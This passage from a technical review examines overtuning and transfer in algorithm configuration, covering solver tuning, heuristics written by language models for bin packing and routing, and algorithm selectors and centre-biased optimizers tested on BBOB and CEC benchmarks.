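Reshuffling takes less computation. The tuner draws a new split into training and validation data for each setting, instead of using the same split throughout. Across all of Nagler and colleagues' random-search runs, this slightly increased overtuning, but in the runs with holdout and ROC AUC it reduced the odds of overtuning by 23% and also lowered test regret. Meta-overfitting rose in those same runs by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. With reshuffling, the winning setting has often had a lucky split, so its score is more inflated, but the search as a whole no longer depends on a single split that may be unrepresentative.

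Another remedy is to stop the search early. Makarova and colleagues (2022) proposed stopping once the largest plausible improvement is smaller than the uncertainty in the best setting's cross-validation score. When Schneider and colleagues added this rule to HEBO, the odds of overtuning fell by about 40%. But the rule made the final models worse on test data nearly as often as it made them better, because some searches stopped before finding a good setting.

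Schneider and colleagues cite experiments by Lévesque (2018) on 118 datasets in which setting aside extra data just for choosing the final setting made the results worse, because it left less data for the search. They also discuss a method Ng proposed in 1997 that deliberately picks a setting somewhat below the top of the validation ranking. It works well when scores are very noisy but can be too cautious when they aren't.

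### Tuning a solver on a single instance

Many solvers make random choices determined by a number called the seed. The same setting can be fast with one seed and slow with another, so a tuner can overtune to seeds as well as to instances. In *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration*, Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017) isolated this effect by tuning SAPS, a solver for logical formulas, on one instance. Their tuner, SMAC, scored each setting by the average number of search steps SAPS needed over 1, 10 or 100 fixed seeds. They then tested the chosen settings on the same instance with 1,000 new seeds.

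With one seed, SMAC quickly found settings that needed very few steps, but the advantage didn't carry over to new seeds. With 10 or 100 seeds, the search was slower, but the settings' advantage carried over better. SMAC's standard procedure, which uses more seeds for the most promising settings, was fast and gave the best results on the new seeds.

Even a setting that works with every seed may suit only that instance. In the two-part formula of Liu and colleagues, the variance of a setting's measured average is

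σ_W² / N + σ_A² · (Σ nᵢ²) / N²,

where N is the total number of runs and nᵢ the number on instance i. σ_W is the typical spread between seeds on one instance, and σ_A is the spread between instances. Suppose both are 10 points and the tuner can afford 100 runs. With 100 seeds on one instance, the measured average has a standard deviation of about 10 points. With one seed on each of 100 instances, it is 1.4 points.

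In tests by Liu and colleagues, their rule of spreading runs evenly over the instances gave estimates with smaller errors than making five runs on each of fewer instances, especially when runs were scarce. It also beat picking an instance at random for every run. The estimates were quite stable once a setting had run on half of the training instances, so a tuner may not need to run every setting on all of them.

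### Other ways solver tuning goes wrong

Tuning to particular seeds is one of seven pitfalls that Eggensperger and colleagues describe. Four others involve faulty measurements:

- **Unchecked answers.** Tuning once appeared to give the solver Glucose record speed, but the chosen setting triggered a bug that made it declare some solvable formulas unsolvable.
- **Runs that don't stop.** If solver runs continue after their time limit, they slow down the machine and distort later measurements.
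- **Slow file systems.** Hundreds of tuning runs that read and write files at the same time can make a solver appear up to 200 times slower.
- **Different calls.** When two tuners gave a solver the location of the same instance file in different forms, its measured running time differed by up to 20%.

Another pitfall is tuning on one type of machine and running the solver on another. Eggensperger and colleagues tuned three solvers on a cloud service and again on a university cluster. The solver that came first on the cloud service came second on the cluster. When they used the cloud-tuned settings on the cluster, that solver came last. They could afford only one such experiment on the cloud service, and they caution that a repeat might give different numbers.

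The most common pitfall is overtuning to the training instances. For the solver Clasp on N-Rooks, a family of chess-based puzzles, settings ranked almost identically on training and test instances, with a correlation of 0.99. On LABS, a family of problems about binary sequences, tuning made Clasp slower even on the training instances. The tuner, SMAC, had judged settings on unrepresentative subsets of those instances. Eggensperger and colleagues estimate that 50 training instances may be enough if they are all similar, but recommend at least 300, and preferably more than 1,000, if they vary a lot.

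*Sampling strategies in automated algorithm configuration* (Anastacio, 2026) compares tuned and default settings more broadly. The study ran six tuners and a random baseline on 20 combinations of solver and instance family. Two of the tuners couldn't handle some of the solvers, which leaves 108 pairings of tuner and problem. In 22 of these, the median result after tuning was worse than the default. Some of these failures probably happened because the tuner had too little time, not because of overtuning. In other cases tuning helped enormously, such as for a solver called SpToRiss, whose running-time score on one family fell from 151 to less than 1.

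LABS was again the hardest family. Tuning ended worse than the default in 10 of its 20 pairings, compared with 12 of the other 88. More computing time may not solve this. Eggensperger and colleagues report that twice as many SMAC runs, each with five times the budget, slightly improved Clasp on the LABS training instances but not on the test instances. They attribute this to differences among the LABS instances, and for such families they recommend a portfolio of settings instead of a single one.

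## Heuristics written by language models, tried on other kinds of problem

The no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Macready proved in 1997, is the exact form of the earlier point that no optimization algorithm beats any other over all possible problems. It covers algorithms that look for the best of a finite number of candidates by testing them one at a time, never the same one twice. A problem is a function f that gives each candidate one of a finite number of scores. For any two such algorithms a and b, and any number m of tests,

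Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where d is a list of m scores and each sum runs over every possible f. Over all problems together, both algorithms therefore see any given list of scores equally often.

Suppose there are three candidates and each scores 0 or 1. That makes eight possible functions, and any algorithm that tests two candidates finds a 1 on six of them. How the algorithm picks its second candidate makes no difference because, when all functions count equally, the first score carries no information about the others.

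In real problems, earlier scores usually carry information about later ones. If the scores in the example can never fall from one candidate to the next, only four functions remain. An algorithm that tests the third candidate first finds a 1 on its first test for three of them, while one that starts with the first candidate does so for only one. Online bin packing also has structure, and some rules are at least as good as others on every input. Best Fit, for example, never uses more bins than a rule that opens a new bin for every item. The theorem therefore doesn't determine how much a packing rule that does well on one class must lose on others.

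### How FunSearch and Evolution of Heuristics found their rules

A heuristic is a rule that usually gives good solutions but doesn't guarantee the best one. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used FunSearch to find heuristics for online bin packing. They wrote the packing program, which puts each item into the bin with the highest score, and the language model wrote only the function that scores the bins. To write each new function, the model received a prompt containing two of the better ones found so far. The search kept several separate populations of programs and periodically replaced the worst half of the populations with copies of good programs from the rest. It sampled about a million programs.

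FunSearch searched on two classes of bin-packing instances, which Herrmann and Pallez (2025) describe in detail in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*. The first had 20 lists of 120 items, with whole-number sizes drawn uniformly from 20 to 100 and bins that hold 150. The second had five lists of 5,000 items, with sizes drawn from a single-peaked Weibull distribution averaging about 40 and bins that hold 100. Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), a 2024 system, used the same five Weibull lists. Its language model writes a short description of each idea as well as the code, and EoH needed far less computing than FunSearch.

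The rules work very well on lists like those used in the search. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) measured excess bins, the percentage by which the number of bins a rule uses exceeds the total size of the items divided by the bin capacity. They call the FunSearch rules from the uniform and Weibull searches FS1 and FSW, respectively.

| Lists | Best Fit | Found rule |
|---|---|---|
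| Uniform, 120 items | 5.81% | FS1: 5.30% |
| Uniform, 250 items | 6.06% | FS1: 4.19% |
| Uniform, 500 items | 5.37% | FS1: 3.11% |
| Uniform, 1,000 items | 4.94% | FS1: 2.47% |
| Weibull, 1,000 items | 4.63% | FSW: 3.66% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.14% | FSW: 0.69% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.00% | FSW: 0.37% |

On the longest Weibull lists, FSW closes 91% of the headroom. *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models* (2025) independently repeated the uniform comparison, and both FunSearch's rule and a newly found one beat Best Fit on all four sets of lists.

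### Ten rules on twelve datasets

Sim and colleagues then tested five found rules on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. Besides FS1 and FSW, these were a second uniform rule from FunSearch (FS2), the main EoH rule, and a rule called EoC from a version of EoH that writes only code. They compared them with Best Fit and four other hand-made rules:

- **First Fit** uses the first open bin with room.
- **Worst Fit** uses the emptiest open bin.
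- **Almost Worst Fit** uses the second-emptiest.
- **Next Fit** considers only the bin it opened last.

Best Fit came first overall and had or tied for the lowest excess on ten of the datasets. FS1 came second and EoC fourth. FS2 was the best on a dataset with small bins but eighth overall, although the paper's conclusion lists EoH as eighth. FSW was the worst of the ten rules on every dataset. Its excess averaged 113%, compared with 5.85% for Best Fit, so it used about twice as many bins.

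Results on the search benchmark also poorly predicted which found rule would do best elsewhere. The EoH rule always beat EoC on the Weibull lists in the original EoH experiments, but EoC was generally better in the larger comparison. EoC was even the best of the ten rules on a dataset of Weibull lists whose parameters differed from those in the search.

Sim and colleagues also checked whether the rules had badly chosen constants. They used the automatic tuner irace to adjust the constants on five new lists from each rule's original distribution. For EoC, they tried every combination in the permitted range and found none better. Across the 12 datasets, tuning the other four rules changed their excess by only 0.6 to 2.5%, up or down. They concluded that the rules were too specialized for any tuning to fix.

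This conclusion is too strong, because they never tuned the constants on any of the new distributions. The experiment also shows that tuning on five lists can easily make a heuristic worse. On the uniform lists with 1,000 items, the retuned FS1 had an excess of 5.16%, more than twice the original's and slightly higher than Best Fit's.

### Why the rules work on some lists and fail on others

FS1 has eleven conditions, but Herrmann and Pallez show that its behaviour is simple. If an item would leave 7 units or less in some bin, FS1 uses the bin with the tightest fit. Otherwise it uses the first bin that would have more than 21 units left, so it never leaves between 8 and 21 units. In the lists used for the search, no item is smaller than 20, so a bin with 15 units left can never take another item. Best Fit often wastes space this way, whereas FS1 leaves the bin open for an item that fills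 it better.

This works only if such an item arrives. On lists from the same distribution with fewer than 90 items, Best Fit does better on average, because FS1 ends with too many half-filled bins. FS1 also does worse if the items are small. If every item has size 10, Best Fit puts 15 into each bin, while FS1 stops at 12 because a thirteenth would leave 20 units, so FS1 needs a quarter more bins. The amended rule in the earlier 4, 4, 6, 6 example also failed because it reserved space for items that didn't arrive.

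FSW is much harder to understand. Its formula combines powers of the item size and the remaining space, and its last step subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score. Herrmann and Pallez couldn't explain the rule from its code, so they compared its decisions with Worst Fit's on 50,000 items. Roughly, FSW puts each item in a bin that the item would fill exactly, if there is one. Otherwise it uses the emptiest open bin that would have more than about 20 units left, and if there is none, it opens a new bin.

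FSW's threshold of 20 results from how its formula behaves with these item sizes and this capacity, and is not written in the code. That probably explains why the rule performs so badly when they change. On another Weibull distribution, with larger items, its results were too poor to fit on Herrmann and Pallez's chart. *Ballad* (2026) still gives the same code as the starting program for its bin-packing search, and describes it as handcrafted.

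Herrmann and Pallez turned the shared idea into a rule with two adjustable thresholds, a and b. The rule puts an item in the tightest-fitting bin if that would leave at most a units free. Otherwise it uses First Fit, Best Fit or Worst Fit to choose among the open bins that would have at least b units left, and opens a new bin if there are none. It used 0.7% fewer bins than FS1 on the uniform lists (a = 5, b = 24) and 0.1% fewer than FSW on the Weibull lists (a = 1, b = 21). On several other uniform and Weibull distributions, with new thresholds for each, it also beat both the rules found by search and the standard ones. All the tuning took a few minutes on a laptop.

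The comparison on other distributions favours the new rule, because the found rules kept their old constants. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that their rule is just as specialized once its thresholds are fixed, and that knowing a better rule than Best Fit existed may have helped them find it. Their experiment still separates the idea behind a rule from its constants, which a program search produces together. The idea of not leaving unusable gaps transferred to other distributions with few small items and long lists, but the constants did not.

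### Specializing on purpose

A rule that works only on one class of instances may be what its user needs. A warehouse that packs the same mix of products every day doesn't need a rule that also does well on eleven other datasets. Best Fit isn't reliable everywhere either. Nikoleit and colleagues used FunSearch to find an instance on which it does about 1.5 times worse than the optimum. On this view, a fair test uses instances like those the user will meet, and the rules found by search pass that test.

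Sim and colleagues' map of the problem supports this view. For each of the ten rules, they searched for 100 lists on which it alone used the fewest bins, and succeeded for all except Next Fit. They then described the lists by ten numerical features and plotted them in two dimensions. The lists on which found rules did best mostly lay apart from those on which hand-made rules did best. FS1's lists lay near Best Fit's, while the lists for each of the three Weibull rules occupied a separate region.

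They also counted how often each rule came within 1% of the winner on lists it hadn't won. FS2 had the highest rate, 28%, compared with 12% for Best Fit, even though FS2 had ranked eighth on the 12 datasets. The new lists all had item sizes between 20 and 100, the range FS2 was designed for. FS2 therefore worked well when items in that range came in an unusual order, but not when item sizes fell outside it.

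Some rules need a closer match to the user's problem than others. On the 10,000-item Weibull lists, FSW's excess is 3.6 percentage points lower than Best Fit's, but on the 12 datasets it is 107 points higher on average. If a user's jobs were equally large, the saving would disappear once about one in 30 resembled those datasets. Having Weibull-distributed items isn't enough, because FSW also came last on the Weibull dataset with different parameters. FS1 is a much safer choice because it halves Best Fit's excess on long uniform lists and came second on the 12 datasets.

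The baseline, Best Fit, ignores the distribution of item sizes, whereas FunSearch could exploit it. A user who knows the distribution well enough to trust a specialized rule could also tune the two-threshold rule, which matched or beat the found rules at a tiny fraction of the cost. Sim and colleagues cite an estimate of $800 to $1,400 for one FunSearch experiment. The good results on matching lists therefore support specialization, but they don't show that specialization requires a language model.

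### Newer searches, other distributions

Searches with a newer language model have found rules with similar weaknesses. In *RAISE*, Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini write packing rules for five Weibull lists, using EoH and two later systems, ReEvo and PartEvo. Each search tried 1,000 programs. The researchers then tested the rules on lists from five other distributions. The table gives the excess bins for lists of 5,000 items and a bin capacity of 200.

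| Item sizes | Best Fit | EoH | ReEvo | PartEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.7% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Normal | 2.8% | 6.3% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Lognormal | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Exponential | 0.3% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Triangular | 3.0% | 5.8% | 3.2% | 4.6% |

All three rules lost to Best Fit on four distributions and beat it on the fifth. Liu and colleagues call this a collapse, but it is far milder than FSW's. The EoH rule used just under 3% more bins than Best Fit on average, whereas FSW used twice as many.

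Bin packing may be an unusually hard case for new rules because Best Fit is so strong. *A2DEPT* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested other problems. In most earlier systems, the language model writes only one function inside a fixed program, and the paper found that a function written for one of these programs can fail inside another. Its system lets the model rewrite almost the entire solver. For each problem, the search used 16 synthetic instances of four sizes, and the final test used established benchmark collections. On facility location, for example, the largest synthetic instances had 200 possible sites and 200 customers, while the test instances had 1,000 of each.

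The next table shows how far the solutions were from the optimum. The baseline is iterated local search, a standard method that repeatedly disturbs a solution and then improves it. The older systems are FunSearch, EoH, ReEvo and a tree-search system called MCTS-AHD, all using the same language model as A2DEPT.

| Problem | Local search | Four older systems | A2DEPT | Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
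| Facility location | 39.0% | 14.1–22.1% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| Vehicle routing | 19.5% | 17.4–24.1% | 8.8% | 6.8% |
| Job-shop scheduling | 19.8% | 26.6–28.2% | 19.0% | 7.2% |
| Independent set | 19.1% | 11.4–17.9% | 4.2% | 4.3% |

These results are more encouraging than those for bin packing. Heuristics from all four older systems beat local search on facility location and on independent set, which asks for the largest group of unconnected points in a network. Two of the four systems also beat it on vehicle routing. A2DEPT beat local search on all four problems, although its lead on job-shop scheduling was smaller than the variation between its own runs. The choice of baseline again makes a large difference. A2DEPT matched Gurobi, a commercial solver, on independent set and did worse than Gurobi on the other three problems.

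Chen and colleagues also directly tested the effect of changing the distribution. They used Solomon's benchmark for vehicle routing with delivery times, which has three kinds of map: customers in clusters, customers at random locations, and a mixture. They searched for a separate solver on each kind, then tested each solver on all three. The entries are average gaps.

| Searched on | Tested on clustered | Tested on random | Tested on mixed |
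|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered | 23.1% | 32.5% | 28.8% |
| Random | 24.4% | 28.4% | 26.1% |
| Mixed | 25.9% | 31.1% | 28.5% |

They point out that no solver's gap on another kind of map was more than about 1.5 times its gap on the kind used in its search. But that comparison is also affected by map difficulty, because random maps are harder for all three solvers. Comparing the solvers on the same kind of map avoids this problem. The largest loss is then on random maps, where the solver from the clustered search has a gap 15% larger than that of the solver from the random search. On mixed maps, the solver from the random search beat the one from the mixed search.

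This is milder than the bin-packing results, but still limited evidence of transfer. The differences within a column are at most about 4 percentage points, while repeated searches on the same problem often varied by 2 to 6 points in Chen and colleagues' main experiments. The table also has no baseline, so it doesn't show whether any solver kept an advantage. All nine gaps are large, and solvers that fit their own maps only loosely have little performance to lose on other maps.

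Changing the test can also change how the search systems rank. In *SimpleEvol*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four systems on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. Their own system, SimpleEvol, drops the populations and specialized prompts and simply shows the language model its earlier attempts and their scores. On random maps, with GPT-4.1-nano writing the heuristics, SimpleEvol came first with an average gap of 12.8%, followed by EoH at 13.1%, FunSearch at 13.9% and ReEvo at 15.9%. On 15 maps from TSPLIB, a standard collection, SimpleEvol was still first at 10.3%, but ReEvo moved up to second at 11.3% and FunSearch fell to last at 21.6%.

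### Do stronger models narrow the gap?

A stronger language model might write heuristics based on more general principles, or it might exploit the quirks of the search instances more. The most direct evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who ran each system with ten language models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini, and ranked the models by their scores on four public tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions.

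One problem Zhu and colleagues tested was flow-shop scheduling, in which every job passes through the same machines in the same order and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. The search used 64 synthetic instances with 50 jobs and between 2 and 20 machines. On 64 new instances of the same kind, stronger models tended to produce better heuristics. On Taillard's benchmark, a standard collection with other numbers of jobs and machines, the fitted trend between model strength and heuristic quality was negative for all four systems. Zhu and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have exploited patterns in the synthetic instances that are absent from Taillard's.

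Their detailed results give this explanation only weak support. Two versions of one model, Qwen3-235B, did far worse on Taillard's instances than the other eight models. With SimpleEvol, their average gaps were 0.60% and 1.12%, while the others' were between 0.24% and 0.31%. Leaving out those two removes about three-quarters of SimpleEvol's downward slope. The strongest model, GPT-5-mini, had nearly the same gap (0.31%) as the weakest, GPT-4o-mini (0.29%). The upward trend on the synthetic instances is just as fragile, because for SimpleEvol it disappears without GPT-4o-mini. The data therefore show neither that stronger models overfit more nor that their advantage transfers.

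On other problems, stronger models clearly helped. In the travelling salesman experiments, the search used random maps with 50 cities. With SimpleEvol, GPT-4o-mini's heuristics had an average gap of 11.8% on new 50-city maps and 16.5% on 200-city maps. GPT-5-mini's heuristics had much smaller gaps, 4.8% and 9.5%, but the increase from the smaller maps to the larger ones was the same 4.7 points.

Chen and colleagues tested six versions of Qwen 3.5, from 4 billion to 397 billion parameters, on vehicle routing and found that results improved steadily with model size. On a scale where 1 is best, A2DEPT's score rose from 0.76 to 0.93 and EoH's from 0.67 to 0.83. *DGA2D* (2026) compared eight more recent models on job-shop scheduling. The gap of EoH's heuristics fell from 28.8% with the smaller DeepSeek V4 model to 22.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Switching from EoH to the new search system had a larger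 effect, reducing the gap to 9.9% with the same DeepSeek model.

However, general ability is a poor guide to which model will do best on a particular problem. *AHD Agent* (2026) reports that EoH found better travelling salesman heuristics with GPT-4o but better vehicle-routing heuristics with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that FunSearch's results didn't depend much on which language model they used, as long as it was trained on enough code.

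Stronger models thus often write better heuristics, including for benchmarks that differ from the search instances, but there is little evidence that these heuristics retain a larger share of their gain when the instances change. If the evaluator runs every candidate on the same five Weibull lists, a rule that exploits an accidental feature of those lists can score higher than one that would work more widely. This can happen even though a more capable model may well be able to identify which features are accidental.

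## Optimizers and algorithm selectors trained on standard test functions

A black-box optimizer, unlike a packing rule, can work on any problem whose solutions are lists of numbers. It searches for the lowest value of a function f(x) without access to its formula. It repeatedly chooses a point x and evaluates f(x) until it has used up its budget of evaluations. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no optimizer is best for every function, so researchers also train selectors to choose among optimizers. Much of this work uses two families of test functions, BBOB and CEC.

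### BBOB and CEC

Black-Box Optimization Benchmarking (BBOB) has 24 functions with known minima. Some are smooth bowls, and others have curved valleys or many local minima. Shifting, rotating or rescaling a function produces more instances of it. According to *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018), the BBOB competition used versions with 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 variables, and optionally 40. The CEC suites come from contests at the IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation. The 2013, 2014 and 2015 suites have 28, 30 and 15 problems respectively, some of which recur in altered form.

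Most studies of selectors on BBOB train on some instances of every function and test on the others, so the test set contains only transformed copies of functions used in training. *A Survey of Features Used for Representing Black-box Single-objective Continuous Optimization* (2024) warns that selectors can pass this test through accidental correlations. A stricter test uses functions excluded entirely from training, or another suite.

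### How a selector works

*Impact of Training Instance Selection on Automated Algorithm Selection Models* (Dietrich, Vermetten and colleagues, 2024) builds a typical selector. The selector evaluates a new function with d variables at 500d points spread over the search space, then computes 29 features from the values, such as how well a quadratic formula fits them and whether the best points lie close together. A trained classifier uses these features to pick one of seven optimizers, which then runs for 2,000d evaluations.

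The sampling was repeated five times and the results averaged to get more stable features. Computing the features therefore took 2,500d evaluations, more than the optimizer was allowed, and the selector's score doesn't count these evaluations.

### Selectors trained on BBOB

Dietrich and colleagues tested the selector on blends, which are weighted averages of 2 to 24 BBOB functions with the minimum moved to a random place. They generated 11,800 blends and added five instances of each of the 24 original functions, 120 in total. They drew training sets from this pool in three ways. The table shows how much of the headroom over the single best solver the selector closed on the remaining functions, when the functions have two variables.

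| Training functions | 24 | 120 | 3,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BBOB functions | −174% | −168% | – |
| Chosen for diverse features | −19% | 11% | 41% |
| Chosen at random | 4% | 22% | 46% |

The selector trained on the 120 original functions lost 1.68 times as much as a perfect selector would have gained, although it had matched a perfect selector on its own training functions. The portfolio bounds described earlier concern training sets that are too small, but size does not explain this loss, because training sets of the same size gave opposite results. The blends did not have extreme features either, since nearly all of them lay inside the region that the original functions span. The random sets had the advantage of matching the test distribution.

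*MA-BBOB* (2023), which introduced the generator for these blends, had already reported that selectors trained on BBOB performed worse than the single best solver. One optimizer dominated the portfolio in that study, so a selector could improve little on always using that optimizer. Dietrich and colleagues removed the dominant optimizer, and the selector trained on BBOB still failed.

Trained models also did worse on other artificial functions. *Assessing the Generalizability of a Performance Predictive Model* (Nikolikj, Cenikj and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments by Škvorc and colleagues in which a model trained on BBOB gave poor results on randomly generated functions, and vice versa. It also cites a failure on YABBOB, a suite from the optimization library Nevergrad. The original YABBOB study, *Per-run Algorithm Selection with Warm-starting using Trajectory-based Features* (Kostovska,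 Jankovic and colleagues, 2022), calls the results only "somewhat poorer". Its selector used data from one optimizer's first steps to choose which optimizer should take over. The first steps on YABBOB correlated little with those on BBOB.

### Robots and drones

In *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models*, Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues (2026) added two practical suites. In one, the optimizer plans a robot's movement through two to eight positions, and in the other it plans a drone's path around 5 to 20 obstacles. Each has 400 problems, compared with 480 from BBOB and 705 from CEC. All the problems have 6 to 30 variables. They ran each of eight optimizers ten times on every problem, then trained selectors on one suite at a time using 62 features. The baseline always picked the optimizer with the best average on the training suite.

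With six variables, selectors rarely beat this baseline on another suite. The main exception was a selector trained on CEC and tested on drone paths, which scored up to 0.8 higher on a scale from 0 (always the worst optimizer) to 1 (always the best). A gain that large means the baseline was very poor, scoring 0.2 or less. With more variables, selectors beat the baseline in a few more cases. For example, selectors trained on the robot problems beat it by about 0.1 to 0.2 with 24 and 30 variables.

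Different selectors succeeded depending on the number of variables and how the researchers had scaled and sampled the data. The researchers made 360 comparisons (12 pairs of different suites, five problem sizes and six ways of computing features), so a few isolated successes are weak evidence of transfer.

Some selectors had learned very little. With six variables, the selector trained on BBOB picked the same optimizer 90% of the time, and the one trained on drone paths 96%. When one optimizer wins on most training problems, a model can score well by always choosing it, but then it can't beat a baseline that does the same.

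Selectors trained on all four suites together did beat the baseline. The test problems came from the same four suites, so the result doesn't show that the selectors would work on a fifth.

*Improving Nevergrad's Algorithm Selection Wizard NGOpt through Automated Algorithm Configuration* (2022) had more success with new suites. It automatically tuned Nevergrad's built-in selector, then tested the result on suites that the tuning hadn't used. The tuned version came first on several of them, though it led the untuned version by only 0.7 percentage points on one high-dimensional suite. It came third on Unit Commitment, a real-world suite.

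### Similar features, similar errors

In *Generalization Ability of Feature-based Performance Prediction Models*, Nikolikj, Kostovska and colleagues (2024) tested whether the features can predict if a model will work on a new suite. They trained models to predict how close each of three optimizers would get to the minimum after at most 100,000 evaluations on functions with ten variables. Separately, they used a statistical test to compare the distributions of 64 features in BBOB and the three CEC suites.

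BBOB's features differed significantly from those of every CEC suite (p = 0.005). For two of the three optimizers, models trained on BBOB made larger errors on CEC than in training. The features of CEC 2014 and CEC 2015 didn't differ significantly (p = 0.69 with one scaling and 0.49 with the other), and models trained on one of these suites generally made errors on the other that were within the range of their training errors. The same was true of five sets of 53 to 57 blended BBOB functions, selected by one procedure to have similar features.

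Exceptions included a model of the optimizer CMA-ES that was trained on CEC 2014 and did badly on CEC 2013, although the two suites had similar features. CMA-ES performed differently on them, and the features did not capture the cause. The test can also miss real differences when a suite has only 15 problems, so a high p-value does not guarantee that two suites are similar.

Nikolikj and colleagues (2023) point out that errors in a similar range aren't necessarily small. The method also requires a collection of future problems to compare with the training suite, and Dietrich and colleagues note that people often want help with only one problem.

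### Optimizers that head for the centre

Optimizers can also exploit regularities in the test functions. In an older set of 13 functions that is still widely used, eight have their minimum exactly at the centre of the search space, where every variable is 0, and four more have it close by. Suppose an optimizer ignores the function and halves every variable at each step. On Sphere, which adds up the squares of 30 variables between −100 and 100, 23 halvings bring the error below 10⁻⁸ from any starting point. If the minimum moves to −20 in every variable, the same procedure still approaches the centre, where the error is now 12,000.

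Kůdela (2023) tested 90 published optimizers for this bias in *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use*, a follow-up to his 2022 article. He ran each optimizer 20 times on each of 13 functions, then shifted the function by 10% of the variables' range and ran the optimizer again. For an unbiased optimizer, the ratio of the two average errors should be near 1. He counted an optimizer as biased if the geometric mean of this ratio over the 13 functions was above 10.

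By this measure, 47 of the 90 were biased, the earliest from 2012. The mean ratio was about 74,000 for the Runge Kutta Optimizer of 2021. The table shows average errors on Rastrigin, a function with many local minima.

| Optimizer | Minimum at the centre | Minimum moved |
|---|---|---|
| Runge Kutta Optimizer | below 10⁻⁸ | 29.9 |
| LSHADE | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| Artificial Bee Colony | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Differential Evolution | 398 | 398 |

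The Runge Kutta Optimizer seems to solve the problem perfectly, but it falls behind LSHADE when the minimum is moved. It still beats Differential Evolution by a wide margin, so a biased optimizer isn't necessarily useless. *A Prescription of Methodological Guidelines for Comparing Bio-inspired Optimization Algorithms* (2020) explains that moving the minimum is a standard remedy. Benchmark designers also rotate functions, because some optimizers benefit from moving along the coordinate axes.

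People designed all of those optimizers. Xu, Zhong and Yu (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Benchmark Disposes*, applied the same kind of test to optimizers written by language models. With five variables, the test flagged 6 of 312 (1.9%), compared with 149 of 325 human-designed ones (45.8%). Most of the language models' programs had won searches on functions of the BBOB type, whose minima mostly lie away from the centre, so the difference doesn't show that language models are less prone to the bias.

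Xu and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with LLaMEA, a system in which a language model writes whole optimizers. The training functions had their minima at or near the centre in 20 searches and at random places in another 20. With ten variables, the test flagged 5 of the 20 final optimizers from the centred searches and none from the others. That difference isn't statistically significant after correction for testing at two problem sizes (p = 0.094).

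Biased programs led at some point in six of the centred searches and three of the shifted ones. They survived to the end in five of those six centred searches, but in none of the three shifted ones. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the language model writes biased code with either benchmark and that the benchmark determines whether that code survives. The bias often came from a single line, such as one that started the search at the centre. On functions with moved minima, the optimizers from the centred searches averaged 0.52, against 0.55 for those from the shifted searches, a difference that could be due to chance.

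### A genetic algorithm that transferred widely

*Discovering Attention-Based Genetic Algorithms via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (Lange, Schaul and colleagues, 2023) reports much better results from training on BBOB. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of points, makes copies with random changes and lets good copies replace their parents. Lange and colleagues replaced two hand-made rules, for which copies replace which points and how large the changes are, with small neural networks that have fewer than 1,500 weights in total. An outer search adjusted these weights on ten BBOB functions with at most ten variables and randomly placed minima.

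They compared the resulting Learned Genetic Algorithm with four conventional genetic algorithms on problems increasingly unlike the training functions:

| Test | Variables | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other BBOB functions | 20 | Beat all four on most functions |
| 86 hyperparameter tuning tasks | 2–16 | Beat most of the four |
| Neural networks for control and image tasks | up to about 50,000 | Competitive with all four |

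In some of the neural-network tests, the algorithm ran for 4,000 generations, although each training run had lasted only 50.

The design probably explains much of this. The two networks receive only the size of recent changes and how each point's value compares with the others in the population. Without the coordinates, they can't learn where minima usually lie, and the same weights work with any number of variables.

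Even so, the first versions overfitted. As training went on, results became worse and less stable on a pendulum-balancing task and a reduced version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Shrinking the weights by 0.5% per round improved these results. Lange and colleagues compared shrinkage rates on these two tasks, so the final results on the pendulum and full-size MNIST aren't fully held-out tests. The other tasks don't have this problem. Most comparisons were with other genetic algorithms, so the results are evidence that the advantage over those algorithms transfers widely, but not that it extends to the best optimizers of every kind.

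### Optimizers for GPU programs

How fast a calculation runs on a graphics processor (GPU) depends on settings such as how many threads work together. Auto-tuning means searching for the fastest settings. In the 2026 conference paper *Automated Algorithm Design for Auto-Tuning Optimizers*, Willemsen, van Stein and van Werkhoven used LLaMEA and the language model o4-mini to write optimizers for this search. They report that the two best were on average 72.4% better than three human-designed optimizers.

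The 72.4% is an average over 24 search spaces (four programs on each of six GPUs), including the 12 on which LLaMEA scored its candidates during generation. The other 12 involve the same four programs on three different GPUs. Willemsen and colleagues don't report an average for those 12 alone, but they judge from the individual results that the optimizers generalize well to the new GPUs. They also picked the two winners from eight generated optimizers by their scores on all 24 search spaces.

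The two winners scored about a third higher than the strongest human design, a genetic algorithm, and more than twice as high as the other two human designs. On a scale where random search gets 0 and finding the best settings immediately gets 1, the winners scored about 0.52. Based on the reported differences, the genetic algorithm scored about 0.39 and the other two below 0.25. Willemsen and colleagues had tuned the genetic algorithm and one of the weaker designs for seven days on the same 12 spaces that LLaMEA used, so those comparisons are reasonably fair, but they didn't tune the third design.

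The winners were picked on the test spaces, but that explains at most part of their lead. The eight generated optimizers averaged 0.43, still above the genetic algorithm, although three of them scored no higher than it did. The genetic algorithm also beat both winners on one of the four programs, a heat simulation. The evidence for transfer to new GPUs is therefore encouraging, but every program tested also appeared in the training spaces.

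## Searching on small problems for use on large ones

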